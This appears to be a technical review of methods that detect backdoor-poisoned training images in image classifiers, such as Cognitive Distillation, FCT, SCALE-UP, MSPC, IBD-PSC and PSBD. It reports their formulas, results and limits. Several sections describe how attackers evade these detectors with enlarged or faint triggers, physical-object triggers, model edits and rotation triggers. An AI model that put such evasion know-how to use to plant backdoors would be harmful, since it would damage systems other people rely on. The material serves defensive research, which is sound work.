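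The experiment supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the training images had the reduced trigger but the test images still had the full one. It shows that part of a trigger is enough to plant a backdoor, but a model trained on the full trigger might still respond to more than that part. It is also unclear whether the mask kept the part that matters. Qi and colleagues' version of the Blended attack usually succeeded with only random halves of the trigger in the training images, so a random 40% might have worked fairly well too.

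Forty percent of an image is also not especially small. The figure counts every pixel that the mask keeps even faintly, whereas the L1 norm gives faint pixels little weight. If 40% of the pixels had a mask value of 0.1 and the rest had 0, the norm would be only about 41 out of a possible 1,024. Detection requires only that poisoned images have smaller norms than clean ones. They usually did, since CD-L had an average AUROC of 96.45% on training data across twelve attacks and three datasets.

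### Where to draw the line

The detection rule flags an image if its mask's L1 norm is at or below a threshold t. A defender with some clean samples can compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their norms and set

t = μ − γσ

where γ controls how strict the rule is. Without clean samples, Huang and colleagues suggest looking at the norms of the whole dataset and flagging those well below the mean or median. They don't specify how far below. Cognitive Distillation thus avoids the need for a reference set when it scores images, but part of that need returns when the defender has to make a decision.

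They tested the rule with γ set to 1, which produces many false alarms. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. The FPRs they measured for CD-L on CIFAR-10 test images were close to this for ten of eleven attacks (11% to 17%), but were 33% to 37% for FC. In a training set of 50,000 images with a 5% poison rate, an FPR of 15% means flagging about 7,100 clean images along with at most 2,500 poisoned ones. A larger γ would reduce the false alarms but miss more poisoned images.

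Depending on the network, the threshold can already miss many poisoned images at γ = 1. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, CD-L found every poisoned test image with a ResNet-18 but only 44% with the much deeper PreActResNet-101, although the attack succeeded every time on both. The same kind of small patch can therefore leave masks of different sizes on different networks, even when it is equally effective. One possible reason is that 100 steps are not enough to find the smallest mask on some networks.

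A defender can also use the ranking without a single threshold. To repair backdoored models, Huang and colleagues treated the 2.5% of training images with the smallest masks as poisoned and the 70% with the largest masks as clean, and ignored the rest. Unlearning with these two groups gave a lower average ASR than when Anti-Backdoor Learning selected the samples. When the poison rate is 5%, the 2.5% group can contain at most half of the poisoned images, but unlearning can work with an incomplete set as long as most of the images in it are poisoned.

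### Blond hair and make-up

Models can learn shortcuts other than triggers, so Huang and colleagues also ran CD-L on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as gender, blond hair and heavy make-up. They trained a classifier for each attribute, took the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for that classifier, and checked which other attributes were unusually common or rare among them.

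Their score for how strongly attribute j predicts attribute i is

s(j, i) = (P_ij − P_j) / max(P_j, 1 − P_j)

P_j is the share of the full training set with attribute j, and P_ij is the share of the small-mask group with it. Suppose 15% of all faces have blond hair, but 90% of the small-mask faces for the gender classifier do. The score is then 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. A score near 0 would mean blond hair is about as common in the small-mask group as in the full training set.

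For gender, blond hair and heavy make-up had the highest scores. Earlier research had already identified both as shortcuts that models use to predict gender in CelebA, so the method recovered a known bias. Brown hair and black hair had negative scores, which Huang and colleagues take to mean that gender is harder to predict for people with those hair colours. But if most people in the small-mask group are blond, few of them can have brown or black hair, which may be a simpler explanation for much of this result.

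The study demonstrates the method but does not measure its accuracy, because nobody has a complete list of the biases in CelebA. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as a bias. Still, the results fit the idea that small masks indicate easy shortcuts of any kind.

This is useful for finding bias but a problem for detecting attacks. Nobody planted the blond hair in CelebA, and the labels are presumably correct, so a defender who treated these photographs as poisoned would be wrong. Deleting them would also make blond people with heavy make-up rarer in the dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that nothing inherent separates a trigger from an ordinary feature applies here. For example, the antlers that help a CIFAR-10 model recognise deer could also produce small masks.

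Huang and colleagues recommend examining images with small masks even when the dataset contains no poison, because these images may reveal biases. This is reasonable when a person can look at the images and decide what to do, but it means that a small mask isn't proof of tampering. If the mask norms roughly follow a bell curve, the rule with γ = 1 will flag about 16% of a completely clean dataset.

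### Settings and cost

The weight α matters more than β. If α is too high, the mask loses pixels the model needs, and if it is too low, the mask keeps pixels the model doesn't need. Either error makes clean and poisoned images harder to tell apart. Huang and colleagues tried α from 0.001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and found that detection was stable between 0.005 and 0.05 for every attack. They also varied β from 1 to 100, which changed how smooth the masks were but had little effect on detection.

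They suggest choosing α by computing masks for a few images and checking that these cover the main object. A defender can do this without knowing which images are poisoned, although it assumes that most of the images inspected are clean. The right value also depends on the version and the dataset:

| Dataset | α for CD-L | α for CD-F |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and GTSRB | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

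The lower values for ImageNet make sense because the size term sums over every pixel, and an ImageNet image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. In the released software, *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"*, α is named "gamma", which is easy to confuse with the γ in the threshold.

Each of the 100 steps runs the masked image through the network and then works backwards to adjust the mask. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, this comes to 5 million passes in each direction. Training the model for 60 epochs, as Huang and colleagues did, takes 3 million, so by this rough count, inspecting the dataset takes about two-thirds more computation than training on it. They trained for 200 epochs on their ImageNet subset, so inspection took about half as much computation as training. CelebA needed 300 steps per image and only 10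 epochs of training.

These figures are only a guide to computing time, and Huang and colleagues report no running times. The work is easy to split across machines because each image has its own mask. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of classes, as it does for Neural Cleanse, an older method that searches for a small trigger pattern for each class in turn. Checking inputs to a deployed model is more of a burden, since each input needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes, compared with the single forward pass that classifies it.

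### Attackers who know about the masks

Huang and colleagues tested three ways of evading the method, all on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. In the first, the attacker makes the trigger larger or more visible so that the model uses more of the image. They enlarged the BadNets patch and made the Blended pattern more opaque. Detection worsened, but the trigger had to be about as large as the main object to escape detection.

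In the second, the attacker weakens the backdoor so that the trigger has less influence on the prediction. Lowering the poison rate hurt Cognitive Distillation less than it hurt the other detectors. Making the Blended pattern fainter was more effective against Cognitive Distillation, especially once the pattern contributed less than 2% of the blend, but by then the attack barely worked.

In the third test, the attacker controlled training, which goes beyond ordinary data poisoning. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the model to be about equally sensitive to every pixel in a poisoned image. The AUROC stayed above 80% for BadNets, Label-Consistent, Trojan, Dynamic and Blended. Three style attacks produced larger masks, but their ASR fell to 40% or less. One of them, the Instagram filter Nashville, succeeded in only 15.6% of attempts.

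Huang and colleagues conclude from these results that an attacker has to give up either attack success or stealth to avoid detection. All their tests fit this conclusion, but those that stayed within data poisoning only changed the size, visibility or number of existing triggers. None used a trigger designed from the start to make the model combine evidence from the whole image.

How much stealth an attacker loses by using a large trigger also depends on whether anyone looks at the data. A person would easily notice a trigger as large as a horse, but people rarely check every image in a large dataset. Some large triggers wouldn't look suspicious even to someone who did.

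### When the trigger is a pair of sunglasses

*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary objects such as sunglasses as triggers. The attacker wants a face recognition model to mistake one particular person for another whenever the first person wears the sunglasses. To do this, the attacker adds faint noise to a few photographs of the target person and keeps the correct labels. None of these poisoned training images show the sunglasses. In the most successful version, the attacker chooses the noise so that training on these photographs changes the model in nearly the same way as training it directly to make the mistake.

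With noise in 10% of the target person's photographs, this version succeeded in 97.8% to 100% of attempts across five pairs of people. A tennis ball used as a trigger for misclassifying cats succeeded in only 10% to 36% of attempts. Dao and colleagues think sunglasses are effective because they cover the eyes and nose, which the model would otherwise use to recognise the face.

They found that Cognitive Distillation doesn't work against this attack, because the model uses a larger region of the image when the trigger is present. The training images also contain noise that imitates the features of the other person in sunglasses, rather than a trigger that a mask could isolate. The face dataset covered only ten volunteers, and the attacker knew the network's architecture, so the attack may be harder to carry out elsewhere. But it was reliable and its trigger wouldn't look out of place, a combination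 that Huang and colleagues' adaptive attackers failed to achieve.

Poisoned images can also lack small masks when the attacker edits the model itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*, start with a clean model and change only its last layer, so that the target class takes in some of the space between classes. The attacker then adds faint noise to a test image until its feature representation falls in that space. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on four datasets. The mask sizes of clean and poisoned images overlapped, and on CIFAR-10 the poisoned images had the larger masks, the reverse of the pattern Cognitive Distillation relies on. Inspecting the training data would not stop this attacker, who tampers with the model after training. The network never learned a compact trigger, which may be why no small part of the image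 was enough to make it predict the target class.

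## How can rotating an image reveal that it is poisoned?

Cognitive Distillation runs each image through the network 100 times. A test that needs much less computation rotates and shifts the image once, then measures how far its feature representation moves. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, found that poisoned samples usually move further than clean ones in a backdoored model.

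The researchers argue that the model overfits the trigger, which varies much less from picture to picture than horses and frogs do. Poisoned images therefore cluster together regardless of what they show. When the researchers rotated the images, this cluster broke up and the poisoned images landed near clean images of their true classes. Clean images also moved, but less.

### Scoring and sorting the images

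The score is called feature consistency towards transformations (FCT):

Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖₂²

Here f(x) is the feature representation of image x, and τ rotates the image by a random angle below 180° and then shifts it horizontally and vertically. The score is the squared distance between the representations before and after this transformation, so a high score means low consistency, despite the name. Suppose each representation has only two numbers. If a clean frog image's representation moves from (3, 1) to (2, 2), the image scores 1 + 1 = 2. If a poisoned frog image's representation starts among those of airplanes at (0, 7) and moves to the same point, the image scores 4 + 25 = 29.

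The model that supplies f needs only two epochs of training. By then, the trigger worked on more than 90% of the poisoned training images. Rotation could then separate poisoned from clean samples in dirty-label attacks, but not in clean-label ones. When rotation disrupts the trigger, the features of a frog labelled "airplane" shift a long way back towards those of other frogs, whereas the features of a poisoned airplane hardly change because they are already close to those of clean airplanes.

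Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model for another five or ten epochs (they give both figures) with what they call an intra-class loss:

L_intra = (1/N²) Σ_{i≠j} cos(c_i, c_j)

N is the number of classes, c_i is the average representation of all images labelled i, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Lowering this loss separates the classes by making their averages point in different directions. In a clean-label attack, it also increased the squared distance between the centres of the clean and poisoned target-class images from 0.25 to 4.96, and the scores then separated. This result is empirical, and it is not obvious why the loss should separate clean and poisoned images with the same label, since it treats them alike.

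The paper's main text leaves out this step, but it appears in BackdoorBench's *defense.d_st* and *defense.d_br*, which document the benchmark's versions of the two defences built on FCT.

After scoring every image, the defender splits the dataset into three groups. The 20% with the lowest scores count as clean, the 5% with the highest scores count as poisoned, and the remaining 75% are uncertain. For CIFAR-10, this gives 10,000 clean images, 2,500 poisoned and 37,500 uncertain. The method needs no clean reference set.

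### How pure are the groups?

The researchers tried all 36 ordered pairs of six changes: rotating, shifting, flipping, cropping, blurring and erasing a random rectangle. With BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10, most pairs produced a clean group and a poisoned group that were both 100% correct after rounding, though about five poisoned images could still remain among the 10,000 supposedly clean ones. Flipping twice failed because it restores the original image. Pairs that ended with erasing a rectangle did somewhat worse, perhaps because the rectangle often misses the trigger.

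These results depend on the network. With BadNets, 100% of the images placed in the poisoned group were actually poisoned on ResNet-18 and VGG-19, but only 21.09% were on DenseNet-161 and 9.00% on ResNet-50. Since 9% of the dataset was poisoned, the ResNet-50 result is no better than picking images at random. Chen and colleagues suspect that squared distance works poorly for long feature vectors. The vectors have 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50 and 8,832 in DenseNet-161, compared with 512 in the other two networks. At least 99.93% of the images placed in the clean group were actually clean on all four networks.

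For the clean-label attack SIG, more than 99% of the images in the clean group were actually clean. But a random selection would also be about 99% clean, because only 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned.

### What a fixed 5% implies

The defender always flags 2,500 of the 50,000 images, however many are poisoned. This limits the result even if the ranking is perfect:

| Poison rate | Poisoned samples | Highest possible TPR | Fewest clean samples flagged | Highest possible poisoned share of all flagged |
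|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10,000 | 25% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 500 | 100% | 2,000 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 100% | 2,450 | 2% |
| 0% | 0 | – | 2,500 | 0% |

Chen and colleagues report a 10% poison rate throughout their main experiments, but both limits still apply. In a dirty-label attack with one target class, they poison 10% of the 45,000 images from other classes, or 4,500 images, and at least 2,000 of these are not flagged. In a clean-label attack, they poison 10% of the 5,000 target-class images, or 500 images, so at least 2,000 of the flagged images are clean.

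Deleting the flagged images would therefore not be enough, because the 2,000 poisoned images left over are far more than the 50 to 100 that Qi and colleagues needed for a working Blended attack. A defender who knew the poison rate could flag a matching share, but defenders rarely know it. The split works better as a way to collect clean and poisoned examples for training, which is how both of Chen and colleagues' defences use it.

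### Unlearning the trigger, or training again

The simpler defence is D-BR, short for Distinguishment and Backdoor Removal. The defender trains an ordinary model on the whole dataset, including the poisoned images. The defender then alternates for 20 rounds between unlearning the flagged images, as in ASSET's optional last step, and relearning, which is ordinary training on the clean group. Poisoned images that the split missed matter less here, because they usually share a trigger with the flagged images.

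Both steps are necessary because unlearning alone steadily reduced accuracy and relearning alone barely weakened the backdoor. Relearning probably also repairs the damage from wrongly flagged images. D-BR reduced the ASR of SIG to 0.24% with an accuracy of 92.73%, even though at least 80% of the images it unlearned were clean.

D-ST (Distinguishment and Secure Training) trains a new network from scratch. It first uses contrastive learning to train the layers that compute the feature representation. This method makes two altered copies of an image and trains the network to represent them similarly. D-ST ignores the labels of flagged and uncertain images in this step, so the network cannot learn from the attacker's labels to group images by their trigger. For the clean group, it also trains the network to represent images with the same label similarly. The defender then trains the final classification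 layer on the clean group, with a small penalty for assigning the flagged images their given labels.

How labels are used matters most for clean-label attacks. When the researchers used all the labels in the first stage, the attack success rate was 99.77% for SIG and 98.34% for Label-Consistent, but below 1% for every dirty-label attack. When they used none, it stayed below 5%, but accuracy fell to 83–86%.

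The experiments covered eight attacks on ResNet-18: two versions of BadNets, two of Blended, and one each of Trojan, SIG, Label-Consistent and SSBA. Chen and colleagues reported only cases in which the undefended attack had an ASR above 85%, which left seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and four on each of the other datasets. The averages were:

| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 92.46% | 97.29% |
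| CIFAR-10 | D-ST | 91.66% | 1.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | D-BR | 92.42% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 74.43% | 99.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | D-ST | 67.79% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | D-BR | 73.36% | 0.07% |
| ImageNet subset | None | 84.95% | 98.19% |
| ImageNet subset | D-BR | 83.03% | 0.02% |

Both defences nearly eliminated the backdoors, and D-BR did so with little loss of accuracy. Anti-Backdoor Learning left an average ASR of 25.75% on CIFAR-10, and DBD, the earlier method that inspired D-ST, left a surprisingly high 96.40%. D-ST lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100, probably because its final layer learns from the labels of only about 100 clean images per class.

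D-BR also takes relatively little compute. The short model needs at most 12 epochs of training, and scoring takes two forward passes per image. Each of the 20 rounds of unlearning and relearning uses only 12,500 images. Together, these steps add roughly a tenth to the 200 epochs of ordinary training.

The sizes of the clean group (20%) and the flagged group (5%) are a compromise. D-BR's accuracy collapsed without a clean group, but when that group covered 80% of the dataset, it could include poisoned images and the ASR rose. The backdoor survived without a flagged group, while flagging too many images reduced accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the ASR after D-ST or D-BR mostly rose with the poison rate, which they attribute to more poisoned samples escaping the filter.

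### Later tests of the ranking

The low ASRs show that the complete defences work against these attacks, but they are weaker evidence that FCT finds poisoned samples well, because relearning can compensate for a poor split. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, tested the split by itself as a baseline for their own detector. They poisoned 9% of CIFAR-10 and set the flagged share to the true poison rate, which a real defender would not know. Random flagging would give a TPR and an FPR of 9%.

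| Attack | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 94.40% | 2.56% |
| BadNets | 87.13% | 3.36% |
| TrojanNN | 80.85% | 10.28% |
| Blended | 23.93% | 7.60% |
| WaNet | 10.18% | 8.87% |
| SSBA | 10.07% | 8.93% |

FCT was little better than chance on WaNet and SSBA, and its result on Blended was far below what the original paper suggests. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues used a faint pattern, with a blend ratio of 0.1. Their good result on SIG is not evidence of how well FCT detects clean-label attacks, because they changed the labels in every attack they tested.

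Some of the figures are doubtful. The table gives a false positive rate of 10.28% for TrojanNN, but a detector that flags exactly 9% of the images and finds 80.85% of the poisoned ones can only have a rate of about 1.9%. The rates for SIG and BadNets are also too high for the stated setting, while those for the three weakest results are consistent with it. Baoyuan Wu is an author of both papers, so the weak results are probably not due to unfamiliarity with the method.

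Zhu and colleagues also deleted the flagged images and retrained, but the average ASR fell only from 98.00% without detection to 96.14%. Even for SIG, the roughly 250 poisoned images that remained were enough for an ASR of 99.97%. This confirms that the split is a poor filter, even when the flagged share matches the poison rate and the ranking is good.

On a dataset of ten dog breeds, the split had an average TPR of 9.28% and an FPR of 9.03%, which is essentially chance. Similar breeds may lie close together in the feature representation, so a poisoned image would move less when it returns to its true class. The dataset also has only 8,000 training images, so two epochs of training may be too few for the backdoor to form.

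FCT did no better against attacks designed to blend poisoned and clean representations. *LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Qi and colleagues' two adaptive attacks and on TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from one class. The AUROC was close to or below 50% for all three. At the best cut-off for the patch version of the adaptive attack, FCT found 28.6% of the poisoned samples and flagged 24.7% of the clean ones. For TaCT, it found every poisoned sample but also flagged 91.7% of the clean ones.

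Guo and colleagues attribute FCT's failure to its reliance on separable features. This is plausible, because if a poisoned horse's features are already close to those of other horses, they will move little when the trigger breaks. But Guo and colleagues also used a different network, EfficientNetV2, and a poison rate of only 0.3%, and they were promoting their own detector. The ResNet-50 result suggests that the network alone could account for part of the failure.

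### Triggers that survive a rotation

FCT works only if the transformation disrupts the trigger. A colour tint looks the same at any angle, and some patches still work after they move. In Wu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a model trained with a BadNets patch in the top-left corner also responded to the patch in the top-right corner, but not in either bottom corner. A poisoned image whose trigger survives the transformation could stay near the target class. Its prediction would then be unusually stable, which some other detectors use as a signal of poisoning.

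Data augmentation during training can also make a trigger robust to rotation. Image classifiers usually learn from images that have been randomly cropped, flipped or rotated, and a model that has seen the trigger at many angles will probably recognise it after a rotation. Chen and colleagues therefore train the short model without augmentation, so a defender whose existing model was trained with augmentation may need to train another one for scoring. Augmentation can also slow down learning of the trigger. Wu and colleagues suspect this is why the small BadNets patch took longer to learn than the clean images in their experiments.

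An attacker could reproduce the effect of augmentation by placing the trigger at different angles and positions in the poisoned images. The trigger might then still work after rotation, however the defender trains the model. Chen and colleagues did not test this or any other attack designed to evade FCT.

Rotation can itself be the trigger. *Just Rotate it* (2022) describes an attack on traffic sign and face recognition that rotates images by a chosen angle and adds no pattern. Rotating 0.01% of the images by 45° gave an ASR of about 70%. Against this attack, FCT's random rotation could remove the trigger from a poisoned image, but it could also add the trigger to a clean one and push its prediction towards the target class. A defender could avoid this by cropping or blurring instead, since most of the 36 pairs of changes worked against BadNets and Blended. But the defender would first have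 to suspect that rotation was the trigger.

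## Why do other methods look for predictions that refuse to change?

FCT flags the images for which the model's response changes most when a defender rotates and shifts them. STRIP and several newer detectors instead flag images whose predicted label hardly changes when the image is disturbed. Both approaches can work on the same attack. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests both on BadNets with CIFAR-10 and reports an AUROC of 100% for FCT and 99.96% for STRIP.

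The methods probably differ because their disturbances affect the trigger differently. Rotation often breaks the trigger, but if the trigger survives a disturbance, the model keeps giving the attacker's answer even when it no longer recognises clean images. Another possible explanation is that the methods measure different things. FCT measures how far the feature representation moves, while most of the others use the label or its probability, and features can move a long way without changing the label. Evidence from five detectors published since 2023 mostly supports the first explanation.

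### Making the image brighter

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies every pixel value in an image by a series of factors and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and any value that would exceed 1 is capped at 1. Earlier research found that a brighter trigger works at least as well as the original. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP brightens the whole image.

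Its score is called scaled prediction consistency (SPC):

SPC(x) = (number of factors n in S for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / |S|

C(x) is the label the model gives to image x, and S is the set of factors, for example {3, 5, 7, 9, 11}. A high score is suspicious.

Suppose a frog has pixel values of about 0.3 and its background about 0.4. A poisoned copy has a small black-and-white checkerboard in the corner. The labels in this example are invented, but the pixel values follow from the multiplication:

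| Factor | Frog | Background | Checkerboard | Label of clean image | Label of poisoned image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 and 1 | frog | airplane |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 and 1 | frog | airplane |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 and 1 | bird | airplane |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | ship | airplane |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | ship | airplane |

Factor 1 is the original image, so the score uses only the other four. The clean image keeps its label at one of them and scores 0.25, while the poisoned image keeps its label at all four and scores 1. With a threshold of 0.5, SCALE-UP flags only the poisoned image. The checkerboard is ideal for this test because multiplication doesn't change its black pixels, and its white pixels are already at the maximum value.

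SCALE-UP screens inputs to a deployed model, such as one rented through a cloud service, using only the predicted labels. A second version also uses about 100 clean images per class to correct for some classes being naturally more stable than others. Guo and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and found an average AUROC of 92.8% without clean images and 93.3% with them. When the model processes all the brightened copies in one batch, prediction takes about 5% longer than with no defence.

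SCALE-UP also proves that a brightened poisoned image keeps the target label, but the proof treats the network as a simple kernel method and requires the number of poisoned samples to approach the number of clean ones. The paper's experiments used poison rates of 5% to 10%, which the proof doesn't cover, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

### When brightening fails

Pal and colleagues looked at individual images that SPC gets wrong. The model's prediction changes for some poisoned images because scaling makes the trigger disappear. For example, a plain white square vanishes once the background also turns white. In a CIFAR-10 image from the Blended attack, the pattern had almost disappeared at a scaling factor of 7.

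Some clean images keep their label at every factor. This often happens when the main object is dark. A frog with pixel values of 0.05 reaches only 0.25 at a factor of 5, so it still stands out against a white background. An image can also turn completely white and keep its label because the model happens to put white images in that class.

In one picture of a cat, only a yellow patch remained visible after brightening, but the model still predicted "cat". It also predicted "cat" when the researchers pasted the patch onto a black image, but not when they pasted it onto another photograph. The patch was an ordinary feature that behaved somewhat like a trigger, though a much weaker one.

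Guo and colleagues acknowledge that SCALE-UP may fail on simple datasets such as GTSRB, where predictions on clean images are also very stable, and when the backdoor is unreliable. Later tests with other networks and settings gave lower scores. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 91.8% in the original paper, 72.6% in Pal and colleagues' tests, and 67.2% in *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024).

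An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can evade it. Guo and colleagues trained a BadNets model to give brightened poisoned images their true labels, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 46.7%, slightly worse than chance. However, a little random noise was then enough to stop the trigger working. The researchers describe the attack as a change to the training objective, but it amounts to training on additional images, so an attacker who can only supply data could probably do the same by adding brightened, correctly labelled images with the trigger.

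### Masking the image first

Pal and colleagues designed mask-aware SPC (MSPC) to avoid these errors. It cleans training sets and needs no clean images, but the defender must be able to compute gradients through a model trained on the suspect data. MSPC darkens each image slightly and applies a mask before multiplying:

x_m = (x − τ) ⊙ m

MSPC(x) = (1/|S|) Σ φ_n, where φ_n = 1 if C(n·x_m) = C(x), and −1 otherwise

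The shift τ is 0.1, which helps a pale trigger remain visible at higher scaling factors. The mask m should keep the important part of the trigger and remove most of the ordinary object, so that the model's predicted label changes for clean images. All images share one mask, whereas Cognitive Distillation computes a separate mask for each image.

The defender needs to know which images are poisoned to find this mask, and needs the mask to find the poisoned images. MSPC deals with this by alternating between the two. It starts with a mask that keeps everything, scores the dataset and treats every image with a positive score as poisoned. It then adjusts the mask to minimise

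(1/N) Σ w_i (1/|S|) Σ KL(F(x_i) ‖ F(n·x_i,m)) + λ‖m‖₁

Here N is the number of images, w_i is 1 for a suspected image and 0 for any other, and F gives the model's class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when two sets of probabilities are similar. This step therefore looks for a small mask that preserves the model's predictions on the suspected images. MSPC then scores every image again with the new mask, and the CIFAR-10 experiments repeated this cycle four times.

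Pal and colleagues present MSPC as free of a manual threshold because it flags every score above 0. A score is above 0 when more than half of the factors leave the label unchanged, so this is the same as a fixed SPC threshold of 0.5. The fixed threshold is usable because the mask and the shift separate poisoned samples from clean ones. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, they raised the TPR from 12.7% to 99.9% and lowered the FPR from 18.3% to 10.4%.

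Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, MSPC found 88% to 100% of the poisoned samples and flagged 10% to 16% of the clean ones. It flagged fewer than 1% of clean samples on two larger datasets, Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. One of the seven attacks was Adaptive-Blend, Qi and colleagues' disguised version of the Blended attack. MSPC detected it with an AUROC of 90.5% at a poison rate of only 0.3%. MSPC did badly on an eighth attack, DFST, with an AUROC of 57.5%. DFST restyles the whole photograph to look as if it was taken at sunrise, so there may be no part of the image that a mask could isolate.

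Good detection did not always remove the backdoor. MSPC found 93.5% of the poisoned samples from the Blended attack on the ImageNet subset, but the retrained model still had an ASR of 89.3%. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the average ASR after retraining was 32.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. These figures are consistent with the backdoor disappearing in two runs and remaining almost intact in the third. False alarms also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 to 9 percentage points.

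Pal and colleagues also optimised a trigger against a known mask. MSPC still detected the backdoor in a model trained on the new trigger, with an average AUROC of 95.5%. The defender's new model may have led to a different mask from the one the attacker had prepared for.

### Scaling the model instead of the image

Pixel values cannot go above 1, but a model's parameters have no such limit. Hou and colleagues therefore leave the image alone and enlarge parameters in the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. Such a layer turns an input a into

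b = γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the inputs, ε is a tiny constant, and the network learns γ and β during training. Multiplying both γ and β by 1.5 multiplies the layer's output by 1.5, so an output of 2 becomes 3.

IBD-PSC first enlarges only the last of these layers, then the last two, and so on, until the model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. If this takes k layers, the defender makes five altered models with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers enlarged. The score is

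PSC(x) = (1/5) Σ F_i(x)_y

where y is the label from the original model and F_i(x)_y is the probability that altered model i gives to that label. An average above 0.9 marks the image as poisoned.

Hou and colleagues built the method to screen inputs to a downloaded model. The defender needs full access to the parameters and 100 clean images with correct labels. In tests with seven attacks, the average AUROC was 99.2% on CIFAR-10, 96.9% on GTSRB and 99.0% on a subset of ImageNet. They also tried the method on poisoned CIFAR-10 training sets with three attacks, and it found every poisoned sample with almost no false alarms.

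Their theoretical argument is that very large feature values push a backdoored model towards the target class. If that class is "airplane", clean images of frogs change to "airplane", while poisoned ones are already classified that way and stay the same. By the same argument, clean images of airplanes should also stay the same and cause false alarms. In tests, IBD-PSC flagged 0.2% of clean target-class images with BadNets, but 17% with ISSBA, 18% with Blended and 69% with WaNet. SCALE-UP did worse in the same tests, flagging between 54% and 94% across eight attacks.

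Averaging over all classes makes this problem look smaller. For WaNet, IBD-PSC flagged 8% of clean images from the other nine classes, so its overall FPR on a balanced dataset is about 14%. A user who submits genuine airplane photographs would still have most of them rejected. The low figure for BadNets is also hard to explain with the theory, and Hou and colleagues describe the behaviour of clean target-class images as unexpected.

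Hou and colleagues tested an attacker who controls training and trains the model to classify clean images correctly even when its parameters are enlarged. The AUROC fell to 81.9% in one WaNet test but stayed above 93% in the other eleven tests. They credit the layer selection for the high scores, since the defender usually enlarges different layers from those the attacker prepared for.

### Switching off part of the network

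*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) disturbs the model with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero. Developers normally use dropout during training to reduce overfitting. *PSBD* applies it after training, on the theory that a trigger should still work when part of the network is missing.

They first tried an existing measure of uncertainty, the standard deviation of the model's confidence in the top class over several runs with dropout. With BadNets, poisoned images had clearly lower uncertainty than clean ones. With WaNet, however, their uncertainty sometimes equalled or exceeded that of clean images, and with Adaptive-Blend it was slightly higher than that of clean training images. Brightening the images as well as using dropout made the gap for WaNet even smaller.

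Li and colleagues then noticed that dropout often changes the labels of clean images in a consistent direction. At a suitable dropout rate on CIFAR-10, about 80% of predictions for clean images changed, mostly to the target class, while those for poisoned images hardly changed at all. Their score, prediction shift uncertainty (PSU), measures how much confidence the original label loses:

PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) Σ P_c,i(x)

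Here c is the label the model predicts without dropout, P_c(x) is its confidence in that label, and P_c,i(x) is its confidence in the same label on the i-th of k runs with dropout. A low score suggests that x may be poisoned.

For example, a model might be 95% confident that a clean image shows a frog, but only 4%, 3% and 2% confident in three runs with dropout. The average of those runs is 3%, so the PSU is 0.92. For a poisoned frog, the confidence in "airplane" might be 99% without dropout and 98%, 97% and 96% with it, which gives a PSU of 0.02. The dropout runs vary equally little in both cases, so their standard deviation could not separate the two images. This may be why the older measure failed on some attacks.

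PSBD cleans training sets. The defender trains the model and needs a set of unlabelled clean images 5% as large as the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender picks a dropout rate at which predictions change for about 80% of the clean images and the gap between these images and the whole training set is widest. The defender then sets the threshold at the PSU value that a quarter of the clean images fall below, accepting a false positive rate of up to about 25%.

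Li and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of three datasets, with a poison rate of 10% for all but Adaptive-Blend, which had 1% or 2%:

| Dataset | Average TPR | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | 95.5% | 19.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% | 12.1% |

PSBD found every poisoned WaNet sample on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% of those from Adaptive-Blend, the two attacks that had defeated the older measure. But a false positive rate of 13.6% on 45,000 clean images means about 6,100 false alarms, more than the 5,000 poisoned samples in the dataset.

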